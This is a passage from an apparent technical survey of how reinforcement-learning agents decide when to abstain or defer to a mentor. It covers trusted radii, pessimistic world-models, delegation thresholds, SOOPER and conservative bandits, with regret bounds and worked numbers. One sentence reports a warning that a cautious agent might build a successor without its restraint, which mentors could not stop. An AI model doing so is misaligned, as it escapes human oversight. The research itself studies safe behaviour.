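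An unknown horizon also does no harm when errors are recoverable. Ortner and Ryabko show that doubling preserves their bound, because later runs can make up for a poor start. However, their agent needs upper bounds on *L* and on how much the starting state can affect total reward, while the mentor-based agent needs neither. Like the policy cover, their method is hard to compute, and they leave an efficient version as an open problem.

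More recently, Kar and Singh (2024), in *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces*, improved the division into cells by using finer cells in promising regions and coarser ones elsewhere. This can reduce the exponent when actions are continuous and few regions are promising. With a finite set of actions, as in the mentor problem, their formula gives an exponent of at least 1 − 1/(2*n*+3), slightly worse than the fixed grid's 1 − 1/(2*n*+2).

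The best possible rate for these continuous problems remains unclear, even without traps. Ortner and Ryabko prove that any algorithm has regret of at least order √*T* on some problem with a continuous state, and this bound does not grow with the dimension. For *n* = 5 and a million steps, √*T* is 1,000, while *T*^(11/12) is about 316,000.

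## Choosing the threshold when the agent can only abstain

The thresholds so far rely on a mentor whose answers make new states familiar. The agent that Liaw and Plaut study has no mentor, only a fallback, so it has to learn by acting. Its threshold is a trusted radius, *m*, and it never acts farther than this from a familiar centre. The radius grows with the length of the run, whereas the mentor-based threshold ε shrinks.

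### The model

In each of *T* rounds, the agent observes an input, a list of *n* numbers. The inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, so the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next. A surgical robot roughly fits this description if each round brings a new patient and the robot decides whether to carry out a routine procedure. As before, the agent either commits to its existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing.

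If the agent commits on input *x*, it earns an expected reward *r*(*x*), which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward is asymmetric because a single action can do enormous harm but rarely brings an enormous benefit. The agent then observes *r*(*x*) plus random noise of typical size *s*.

The reward for committing changes at a bounded rate:

|*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

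Committing also earns a positive reward at the origin, which represents the most familiar input. Together, these assumptions limit the harm from committing at distance δ from the origin to less than *L*δ. Methods that use a fallback with known slack, which the next section covers, usually assume a fixed limit on the harm from any single action instead.

Regret compares the agent with the best action for each input, which earns *r*(*x*) when *r*(*x*) is positive and 0 otherwise. Because rewards never exceed 1, an agent that always abstains has a regret of at most *T*, so a useful algorithm needs a regret bound lower than *T*.

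### One incautious action can cost too much

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can be disastrous here (Theorem 4.1). Suppose that *r*(*x*) = 1 − *L*‖*x*‖ and that the agent commits in the first round whatever the input is. Its expected regret in that round is at least

*L* · E‖*x*‖ − 1.

If the average distance E‖*x*‖ is infinite, so is the expected regret, and nothing the agent does later can reduce it.

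An average can be infinite even when most inputs are near the centre. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. In its standard form, half of all inputs lie within 1 of the centre, and only about 1% lie farther away than 64. But in the tails, distances ten times larger are only about ten times rarer. With *L* = 1, inputs at distances between 100 and 1,000 add about 1.5 to the expected loss, and so does each tenfold range beyond that, so the expected loss is infinite.

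Neither waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commit nor committing with some fixed probability helps. The agent has to take the input's distance into account. The argument is much weaker for distributions with lighter tails. If inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 5 and *L* = 1, the expected regret of one blind commit is only about 0.96.

### When every input is far away

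Caution also has a limit, because if every input is very unfamiliar, the agent has no inputs it can safely learn from. Liaw and Plaut show this by placing every input at distance *T* from the origin (Theorem 4.2).

Consider two possible tasks. In one, committing always earns 1. In the other, it earns 1 − *L*‖*x*‖, which is 1 − *LT* for these inputs. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent behaves identically in both tasks until it first commits. Let *p* be the probability that it ever does. In the harmful task, its expected regret is at least *p*(*LT* − 1). In the beneficial task, it is at least (1 − *p*)*T*, because an agent that never commits gives up a reward of 1 in every round. The average over the two tasks is therefore at least

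½ · [*p*(*LT* − 1) + (1 − *p*)*T*] ≥ ½ · min(*LT* − 1, *T*).

The regret in at least one of the tasks must be this large, and it grows in proportion to *T*. With *L* = 0.5 and *T* = 1,000, it is about 250.

This is close to Heaven or Hell, except that the bad outcome is one huge loss instead of a permanent trap. The proof depends on moving the inputs farther away as the run gets longer. If the distribution stays fixed, a radius that grows with *T* eventually contains nearly all the inputs, and the algorithm relies on this.

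### The algorithm

Before the run starts, the agent divides the input space into cubes, called bins, with sides of length *w* = *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)). It trusts every bin that contains a point within *m* = ln *T* of the origin. In each round, it then does the following:

1. If the input is outside all the trusted bins, the agent abstains.
2. Otherwise, it looks up the number of times it has committed in the input's bin, *k*, and the average reward it observed there, *μ̂*. If *μ̂* + γ(*k*) + *L*√*n* · *w* is below zero, it abstains.
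3. In all other cases, it commits and updates the bin's average.

The quantity γ(*k*) is a margin of error for the average:

γ(*k*) = √(*C* · (*s*² + *nL*²*w*²) · ln(2*T*⁴) / *k*),

where *C* is a constant (2 is enough for noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's). It allows for noise and for differences between inputs in the same bin. The extra *L*√*n* · *w* is the most that rewards can differ between opposite corners of a bin. If the whole sum is negative, even the best input in the bin is almost certainly harmful. The agent has then certified the bin as harmful and never commits there again. It could not correct a wrong certification, because abstaining gives it no new rewards from that bin.

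The agent therefore abstains outside the radius, however good committing might be. Inside the radius, it keeps committing in each bin until the evidence rules out a benefit. It always commits in an untried bin there, because the margin of error is infinite.

For a million rounds in one dimension, the radius is 13.8 and the bins are 0.01 wide, so there are about 2,760 trusted bins. The table shows how long the agent takes to certify a bin if *r*(*x*) = 1 − |*x*| and the noise has size 1. It assumes that each observed average equals the true average.

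| Distance from origin | Average reward in the bin | Commits before the agent stops | Total loss in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 470 | 230 |
| 3 | −2 | 29 | 58 |
| 11 | −10 | 2 | 20 |

The agent quickly recognises a very harmful bin but may never recognise a slightly harmful one. If inputs were spread evenly over the trusted region, each bin would receive about 360, so the agent would still be committing at distance 1.5 when the run ended. Total loss per bin is larger near the break-even point, even though each mistake there is small.

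A single commit can lose at most about *L* times the radius, or 13.8 in this example. The formula for the radius doesn't include *L*, so this loss may be unacceptable when *L* is large. With *L* = 100, one commit could lose about 1,380, and committing just once in every bin could lose a total of 1.9 million, which is more than an agent could give up by abstaining for the whole run.

### Where the regret comes from

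For a general radius *m* and bin width *w*, the proof gives a bound with four parts. Leaving out constants, they are

- *L* · *m*^(*n*+1)/*w*^*n*, because there are about (*m*/*w*)^*n* bins and the first commit in each can lose up to *Lm*;
- *s*² · ln *T* · *m*^*n*/*w*^(*n*+1), for the further commits needed to recognise harmful bins through the noise;
- *L* · *wT*, for bins so close to break-even that the agent may never certify them;
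- *T* · P(distance ≥ *m*), for inputs outside the radius.

Narrower bins reduce the loss near break-even but give the agent more bins to learn about and less data for each. If we ignore *m* and the logarithm, the noise part is of order 1/*w*^(*n*+1) and the break-even part is of order *wT*. They are equal when *w* = *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)), which is the published setting.

With this width and *m* = ln *T*, the expected regret is of order

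(*L* + *s*²) · *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) · (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* · P(distance ≥ ln *T*).

On their conference poster, Liaw and Plaut label the part before the plus sign "discretization error" and the part after it "tail error". The tail error accounts for reward lost to over-deferral. The agent abstains on every input beyond the radius and may give up a reward of up to 1 each time. It gives up nothing when committing would have been harmful, so the loss reaches the full tail error only if the existing policy works well on unfamiliar inputs.

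Almost none of the discretization error comes from over-deferral. With probability at least 1 − 1/*T*, all the bins' averages stay within their margins of error, and when they do, the agent certifies a bin only if every input in it is harmful.

The exponent is typical of bandit problems in which rewards change at a bounded rate. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a textbook, describes a standard method for inputs and rewards between 0 and 1. Its regret is of order *T*^(2/3) · (*LK* ln *T*)^(1/3), where *K* is the number of actions. In one dimension, the cautious agent's regret has the same power of *T* even though its losses can be unlimited, but it has more logarithmic factors and includes the tail error.

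The logarithms still matter at practical horizons. For a million rounds in one dimension (*n* = 1), with *L* + *s*² = 1 and all constants set to 1, the discretization error is 10,000 × 191, or 1.9 million. Always abstaining has regret of at most 1 million, so the bound gives no information. It becomes informative at about 24 million rounds for *n* = 1 and about 9 × 10^19 rounds for *n* = 2.

More dimensions also leave the agent with too little data per bin. With a million rounds and *n* = 5, there are about 50 billion trusted bins. Unless the inputs cluster tightly, the agent will almost never see the same bin twice. It will then commit on nearly everything inside the radius without learning from its mistakes, leaving the radius as its only protection.

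### The price of over-deferral

The tail error depends on how quickly inputs become rarer with distance. The table gives the expected number of inputs outside the radius for three distributions.

| Chance that an input is at distance *r* or more | *T* = 1,000,000 | *T* = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *e*^(−*r*/2), an exponential tail | 1,000 (0.1%) | 32,000 (0.003%) |
| *r*^(−2), a power-law tail | 5,200 (0.5%) | 2.3 million (0.2%) |
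| *r*^(−1), a heavier power-law tail | 72,000 (7%) | 48 million (5%) |

For the exponential tail, the chance of falling outside the radius is *e*^(−(ln *T*)/2) = *T*^(−1/2), so the expected number of rounds outside it is √*T*. For the power law with exponent 2, the expected number is *T*/(ln *T*)², or about 5,200 in a million rounds. With tails as light as a normal distribution's, the expected number goes to zero as *T* grows.

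In every row, the share of inputs outside the radius shrinks as *T* grows, as it does for any fixed distribution. Regret is therefore always sublinear, but it can be very close to linear when the tails are heavy. With an exponent of 1, making the run a thousand times longer reduces the share only from 7% to 5%.

The choice of units matters, as it does for ε. Halving the unit doubles every distance but leaves the radius at ln *T*. The rate of the exponential tail then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the number of inputs outside the radius in a million rounds rises from 1,000 to about 32,000.

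### A larger radius for heavy tails

A designer who knows how heavy the tails are can choose a better radius. Suppose that the chance of an input at distance *r* or more is about *r*^(−α), and set the radius to *T*^*c*. The tail error becomes

*T* · (*T*^*c*)^(−α) = *T*^(1−*c*α).

A larger *c* reduces the tail error, but the number of bins grows in proportion to the *n*th power of the radius. For *c* up to 1/(*n*+2), and leaving out constants and logarithms, this raises the discretization error to

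*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2) + *cn*).

Liaw and Plaut note that a small *c* improves the overall bound to order *T*^(1−*c*α). They do not calculate the best value, but setting the two errors equal gives

*c* = 1/((*n*+2)(*n*+α)).

For *n* = 1 and α = 2, this is 1/9, and both errors are of order *T*^(7/9). The table shows the effect of different radii over a million rounds.

| *c* | Radius | Tail error | Discretization error |
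|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 250,000 | 20,000 |
| 1/9 | 4.6 | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.20 | 15.8 | 4,000 | 160,000 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

For a million rounds, the generic radius ln *T* is 13.8, which is larger than *T*^(1/9). Since *T*^(1/9) overtakes ln *T* only after about 26 trillion rounds, the better exponent means a smaller radius and more abstention in any realistic run. In return, the agent has fewer bins to learn about.

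The designer can do slightly better by also widening the bins. For α of at least 1, balancing all the parts of the bound gives *c* = 1/(α(*n*+2) + *n*) and *w* = *T*^(−*c*α). With *n* = 1 and α = 2, the radius is 7.2, the bins are 0.019 wide, and each error falls to about 19,000.

α may be unknown in advance. However, the agent sees every input even when it abstains, so it could estimate how common distant inputs are before taking any risk. Abstaining on the first 10,000 inputs would forgo at most 10,000 in reward, which is 1% of the maximum for a million-round run. But estimating a tail from a limited sample is difficult, and the published proof covers only a radius fixed beforehand.

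### Why this radius grows and ε shrinks

The two kinds of threshold appear to give opposite advice about long runs. The table compares the published settings in one dimension.

| Horizon *T* | Trusted radius, ln *T* | Bin width, *T*^(−1/3) | Mentor-based ε, *T*^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |

The bin width is the closest counterpart to ε. Both determine how far the agent applies what it learned in one situation to another, and both shrink as the run gets longer. The trusted radius determines how far the agent may go to learn something new. The mentor-based agent has no equivalent of this radius because it can ask its mentor at any distance.

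The radius can grow because the loss from a mistake does not depend on *T*. If *L* = 1, a commit at distance 10 loses less than 10, which is less than 1% of the largest possible reward over 1,000 rounds and less than 0.001% over a million. A longer run also gives the agent more time to benefit from what it learns.

When moves are irreversible, by contrast, the same mistake loses more reward in a longer run. The total risk therefore has to go to zero as *T* grows, which is why ε shrinks.

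What the agent learns from acting matters too. In the abstention model, the agent sees a low reward after a bad commit, which helps it avoid the same bin later. The mentor-based agent never observes how risky its actions were. Plaut and colleagues justify this by noting that in reality, apart from occasional close calls, one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Acting in an unfamiliar state would therefore add risk without teaching that agent anything, while asking the mentor teaches it the right action at no risk.

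A designer should therefore choose between these rules according to what the worst mistake would do. A growing radius suits a factory robot that sometimes ruins an expensive part, provided the factory can absorb the cost and keep running, but it would be reckless for a robot that could kill a patient. If the first commit in each of the 2,760 trusted bins carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the run for good, an agent that tried every bin would have about a 6% chance of surviving.

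### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on artificial one-dimensional inputs in runs of up to 500,000 rounds. They drew the inputs from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a standard Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere, which means the existing policy generalises perfectly, or 1 − |*x*|, which means it is useful only within 1 of the origin. They added normally distributed noise with variance 1 to this reward.

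The experiments compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, the standard textbook method. Lipschitz UCB1 also divides the inputs into bins and uses an optimistic estimate for each, but it has no trusted radius. Each algorithm ran ten times with different random seeds.

The authors report the results as plots. In the table, the values for always committing and always abstaining are the expected regret after 500,000 rounds, calculated from the experimental design. The last two columns summarise the authors' descriptions.

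| Inputs | Reward for committing | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | does well | does well |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | does well | does well |
| Normal | 1 − \|*x*\| | 480,000 | 88,000 | does well | does well |
| Cauchy | 1 − \|*x*\| | infinite | 140,000 | "abysmal" | does well |

The last row matters most. Cauchy inputs regularly land in regions the agent has never seen, and Lipschitz UCB1 tries committing in each of them, sometimes very far from any earlier input. The cautious algorithm abstains there. It certifies many bins as harmful early in the run, and then the number levels off.

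The second row shows the reward lost to this protection. At 500,000 rounds the radius is 13.1, and about 4.8% of Cauchy inputs fall outside it. When committing always earns 1, the cautious algorithm therefore gives up about 24,000 in reward. It still does far better than always abstaining, but Lipschitz UCB1 avoids this loss because it tries distant inputs.

With normally distributed inputs, the radius has practically no effect because it extends almost six standard deviations from the centre, so only the two Cauchy scenarios test the threshold. The comparison leaves out other risk-sensitive methods because the authors could not find one that suited the same problem. They present the simulations as an illustration and say that rigorous experiments are beyond the paper's scope. Experiments with several radii and more dimensions would be especially useful, since the theory gives little guidance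 on either at these horizons.

### What the agent has to know

The algorithm needs the values of *T*, *L* and *s*. An unknown horizon *T* is the easiest to handle, because the doubling trick works when later rounds can make up for a poor start.

The other two values, *s* and *L*, are harder to set. If the designer underestimates the noise *s*, the agent may certify a good bin as harmful after a few unlucky results and never discover the mistake. If the designer overestimates *s* by a factor of two, the agent needs about four times as many commits to recognise a harmful bin. An error in *L* has less effect on certification when the bins are narrow, but *L* also determines how much a commit near the edge of the radius can lose. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future algorithms could adapt to unknown values.

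They also point out that the current algorithm wastes information, because each commit affects only its own bin. Suppose that *L* = 1 and the agent has established that committing at 13 earns −12. Rewards can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance, so committing must be harmful everywhere between 1 and 25. The agent could avoid all those bins without testing each one. Good results could similarly extend the trusted region. If *L* = 0.1 and committing at some point earns 0.8, committing cannot be harmful anywhere within 8 of that point. Expanding the radius this way would be much less risky than basing it only on *T*.

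### Inputs that are not independent

The guarantee also requires independent inputs from a fixed distribution, but real inputs often drift over time or depend on one another. For example, a hospital might start to receive older patients, or several similar emergencies in one night.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, relax this assumption in a related problem, where a learner predicts one of two labels or abstains. Most prediction theory assumes that inputs are either independent or all chosen by an adversary. Here, an adversary mixes any number of its own inputs into a stream of independent ones, and the learner cannot tell which are which. Wrong predictions always count as mistakes, but abstentions count against the learner only on the independent inputs.

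Suppose the adversary fixes its inputs in advance and the correct labels follow a rule from a class with VC dimension *d*. For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner can keep its mistakes over *T* rounds to order *T*^α and its needless abstentions to order *d* · *T*^(1−α). Essentially the same trade-off is possible when abstaining hides the correct label, as in Liaw and Plaut's model. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no learner can achieve a better trade-off for every such class. Ignoring constants, a learner with *d* = 1 and a million rounds could make about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 needless abstentions.

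The learner does much better if it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and always sees the correct label afterwards. With *d* = 1, it then averages at most 48 mistakes and about two needless abstentions in a million rounds. This is a good reason for designers to collect plenty of data on normal operation before deployment.

These results suggest that an agent can learn when to abstain without fully independent inputs. But every mistake in this problem carries the same fixed penalty. A limit of 48 mistakes would offer little protection if a single mistake could do as much harm as a distant commit with Cauchy inputs.

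### No error is irreparable at every horizon

The most important limitation is how the model defines a catastrophe. A loss of size *T* in one round counts as irreparable because it makes the regret for a run of *T* rounds linear. But Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any particular loss. A loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 10,000 rounds, but over 10 million rounds it is only 0.1% of the largest possible reward.

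For the surgical robot, this would mean that enough successful operations could compensate for a death. A designer could assign a death a larger penalty, but any finite penalty has the same problem. The paper suggests that future work could instead model catastrophes as inescapable traps. In such a model, a longer run would no longer justify more exploration, so the argument for a growing radius would not apply.

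## Deferring on a model's uncertainty or on a reward budget

A distance threshold works only if nearby states carry similar risks. If designers lack an encoding that ensures this, they can have the agent defer on other grounds. An agent that learns a model of its environment can defer when the model doesn't rule out a disaster. If the fallback's reward is known, the agent can defer when a bad result would leave its total reward too low. These rules still need a threshold, but it applies to a probability, a predicted cost or a sum of rewards.

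### Planning for the worst plausible environment

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that begins with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent assigns each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Because a model's predictions can depend on the whole history, the agent never has to judge whether two states are similar.

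A number β between 0 and 1 controls the agent's pessimism. At each step, the agent adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. Value is expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, a reward *k* steps away counts γ^*k* times as much as an immediate one.

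Suppose a surgical robot has three models with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A new suturing technique has a value of 0.9 in the most likely model and 0 in the next. The usual technique has a value of 0.6 in both. With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the most likely model and tries the new technique. With β = 0.95, it considers the two most likely models, and the new technique's worst case is 0, so it uses the usual one.

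On its own, such a robot might never learn whether the new technique works. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their current probabilities. It calculates the value of following that mentor in that world, and defers to the real mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

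The agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either, so the agent could lose a lot of reward along the way. In one example where the agent surpasses its mentor, the mentor flips a coin between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

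### Events that have never happened before

The main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let *E* be any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, such as a particular kind of surgical accident. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* · *w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true environment and *c* is a constant that depends on *E*. The mentor might still cause *E*. The designer doesn't have to describe *E* or even think of it.

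The proof relies on the list of models including a pessimistic variant of the true environment, which is identical to it until *E* happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until *E* happens, no observation can distinguish the variant from the true environment, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed at *c*. If β is high enough to keep the variant under consideration, any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

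The product *c* · *w* is the variant's prior probability. If this is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the agent could first watch the mentor act, which would raise the probability of the true environment but would not change *c*. If the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its description, and the variant takes 20 more bits to describe than the true environment, *c* is about one in a million however long the agent watches.

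*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar protection more simply, with an agent that maximises ordinary expected value instead of singling out the worst model. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*W*, for a large *W*. (The paper calls this number *L*, which here already stands for the local generalization constant.) After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose if the plan might lead to −*W*.

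The agent hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the value of its best plan is −1 or lower. To see what this means, suppose that with probability *q* every reward from now on will be −*W*. Rewards are otherwise at most 1, so the value of the best plan is at most

(1 − *q*) − *Wq*.

This reaches −1 when *q* = 2/(*W* + 1). The trigger therefore always fires once the probability of permanent disaster is that high, and may fire earlier if the alternative is worth less than 1. The designer leaves the trigger at −1 and adjusts *W*.

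A larger *W* makes the agent more cautious but gives the mentors more work. The expected number of these safety deferrals over the whole run, however long, is at most

*W*/(1 − γ) · ln(1/*w*).

The table applies both formulas with γ = 0.99 and a true environment whose prior probability is about one in a million.

| *W* | Disaster probability that forces deferral | Limit on expected safety deferrals |
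|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 12,500 |
| 99 | 2% | 137,000 |
| 999 | 0.2% | 1.4 million |

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent never causes an event *E* before a mentor does if *W* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises *E* and *C* is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required *W*. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs a *W* above 10^30 even if *C* is zero. The limit on deferrals grows in proportion to *W*, which makes it too high to be useful for complicated catastrophes.

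Caution also makes the agent miss some good outcomes, because the rule treats all novelty alike. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may never reach outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that the mentors are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

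Neither agent is practical. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models.

### A cutoff for unlikely hypotheses

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning replaces the infinite list with *N* hypotheses. Each describes a finite-state MDP and how a human advisor would behave in it. The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state takes an optimal action with probability greater than some minimum *p*.

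The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. After a fixed number of steps, it samples again. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on its list. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent delegates the decision. After each step, it updates its beliefs and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η.

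Without this threshold, an absurdly unlikely hypothesis could block an action indefinitely. But the agent might delete the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(*N* − 1). A lower η reduces this risk and leads to more delegation. The proof shows that each delegation gives the agent information of at least order η*p*, while its initial uncertainty is only ln *N*. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln *N*/(η*p*). With 100 hypotheses and *p* = 0.1, leaving out constants, the choices look like this:

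| Threshold η | Chance of deleting the truth, at most | Limit on expected delegations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 46,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99% | 460,000 |

The best threshold depends on how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount factor of γ, the effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy lets η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The regret, as a fraction of the largest possible reward, then shrinks at the same rate, while the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, these factors are 1% and 100. Regret is measured against the optimal policy, so an agent with low regret may do much better than its advisor.

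The number of delegations by Kosoy's agent grows with *T* as *T*^(1/4), whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues queries its mentor on the order of *T*^(3/4) times even in one dimension under the published settings. Kosoy's agent can delegate so rarely because it only has to distinguish between *N* hypotheses, but its regret bound grows slightly faster than *N*^1.5. With *p* = 0.1, two actions, modest losses from recoverable errors and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound becomes informative at a horizon of about 5,000 steps for two hypotheses and about 5 × 10^14 for 100.

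A reader commenting on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on an earlier version of this approach, explains why the threshold for delegating should fall as the horizon grows. Suppose each delegation causes a loss of *c* because the advisor is imperfect, and the agent acts alone whenever its expected long-run loss from doing so is below *c* · *t*^(−1/*x*), where *t* is the horizon. The total loss from acting alone is then at most about *c* · *t*^(1−1/*x*). The agent delegates at most about *t*^(2/*x*) times, for a total loss of at most about *c* · *t*^(2/*x*). The two bounds are equal when *x* = 3.

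For a million steps, the threshold is therefore *c*/100, whereas the break-even rule for a single decision would let the agent risk a loss of up to *c*.

### Comparing the agent with a mentor who takes over

The performance guarantees for the two idealised agents are weaker than Kosoy's in an important way. Both guarantees compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation, so they don't count the losses from any catastrophe that has already happened. Only the separate theorems about unprecedented events guard against such catastrophes. Kosoy's guarantee compares complete runs from the same starting state, so it counts the losses from an early catastrophe in full.

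For the Golden Handcuffs agent, Ebtekar and Cohen show that the squared gaps between the best mentor's value and the agent's sum to at most order *T*^(2/3) · ln *T* over *T* steps. They describe this as regret of order just above *T*^(2/3). But many small gaps can add up to much more than their squares do, so this bound alone guarantees only that the sum of the gaps themselves is at most of order *T*^(5/6), ignoring logarithms, which is still sublinear.

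Learning what the mentors know takes a lot of their time. At step *t*, the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability *t*^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, around the millionth step, the agent acts alone for about 100 steps between mentor periods of about 230 steps. Mentors therefore choose about 70% of actions, not counting safety deferrals. Around the trillionth step, they choose about 4%.

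Raising *W* also weakens the performance bound. One term in the bound, 6(*W* + 1)² · *T*^(2/3), exceeds the largest possible total until *T* is above 216(*W* + 1)^6. For *W* = 99, that threshold is about 2 × 10^14 steps. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether any setting balances safety and performance well enough for real tasks.

### Switching to a cautious policy

A robot can more easily learn a model of how its own body and surroundings move. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model in an algorithm called SOOPER, which falls back on a cautious policy that designers obtained from a simulator or recorded data. The task has a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for each collision. In every episode, the expected total cost, discounted over time, must stay within a fixed budget. The robot starts afresh after each episode.

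Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost. The estimate assumes that the robot takes the proposed action once and then follows the cautious policy. It includes a penalty for each step, proportional to the model's uncertainty at that step. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the cautious policy.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the model predicts a further cost of 2, ignoring discounting. If the uncertainty penalty adds 1.5, the total is 9.5 and the robot acts. If it adds 3, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. After more data have reduced the penalty, the robot may be allowed to take the same action.

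The algorithm is cautious on the real robot but plans optimistically, training the next policy in simulated runs of the learned model with a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A simulated run ends whenever the switching rule would call for the cautious policy, and the policy in training receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would go on to collect. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can collect more reward by staying within the budget.

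Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies the cost constraint in every episode. Compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, its regret over *N* episodes is of order

Γ^(7/2) · √*N*,

where Γ measures how much information the data can provide about the robot's dynamics. This is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about *N*^(1/7), which is true of very smooth dynamics but not of every kind that the assumptions allow.

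The penalty in the safety theorem is also very large. For a robot with four state coordinates, costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99, random disturbances of size 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and the remaining constant set to 1, the penalty is about 5,900 times the model's uncertainty. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add about 590 to the estimated total cost, though the true total cannot exceed 100. The robot would follow the cautious policy almost all the time. A designer would have to choose a much smaller penalty, which the theorem would not cover.

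The experiments are more encouraging. Wendl and colleagues estimated the model's uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. In five simulated tasks, they trained the cautious policy on slightly wrong dynamics and then let the agent learn on the correct ones. SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout training in all five tasks and performed as well as or better than every competing method that also satisfied it. It also outperformed the other methods when it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions.

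SOOPER was then tested on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. It satisfied the constraint throughout training and, by the end, earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward.

These results do not show that SOOPER could avoid a fatal error in a single long run. The constraint limits the average cost of an episode, which still allows an occasional accident. A car that hits a tyre can also go back to the start. The SOOPER paper lists learning without resets and stricter constraints on particular states as open problems.

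### How a surplus limits the number of fallbacks

An agent without a model of its environment can also decide when to defer, if it knows how well its fallback performs. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) introduced this approach with the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

The agent chooses between a default action, which earns μ₀ per round on average, and several alternatives with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. After every round *t*, its total expected reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀*t*. The surplus is the total expected reward minus this minimum. Each round of the default action adds a known amount, αμ₀, to the surplus, which lets the agent try the alternatives.

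Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action that looks best under optimistic estimates. It then calculates the surplus that would remain if every uncertain reward, including the new action's, were at the low end of its plausible range. The agent takes the action if this surplus is at least zero and otherwise takes the default.

For example, let μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The requirement is 0.45 per round, so each default round adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untested action might earn nothing and use up 0.45 of the surplus, so nine default rounds build enough for one trial. Suppose that ruling out ten poor alternatives takes 50 trials each, 500 in total. The agent then needs at most 4,500 default rounds, which is 45% of a run of 10,000 rounds but only 0.045% of a run of 10 million.

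The table shows how this changes with the worst average reward that a trial could have.

| Worst possible reward | Largest shortfall | Default rounds per trial | Fallbacks for 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
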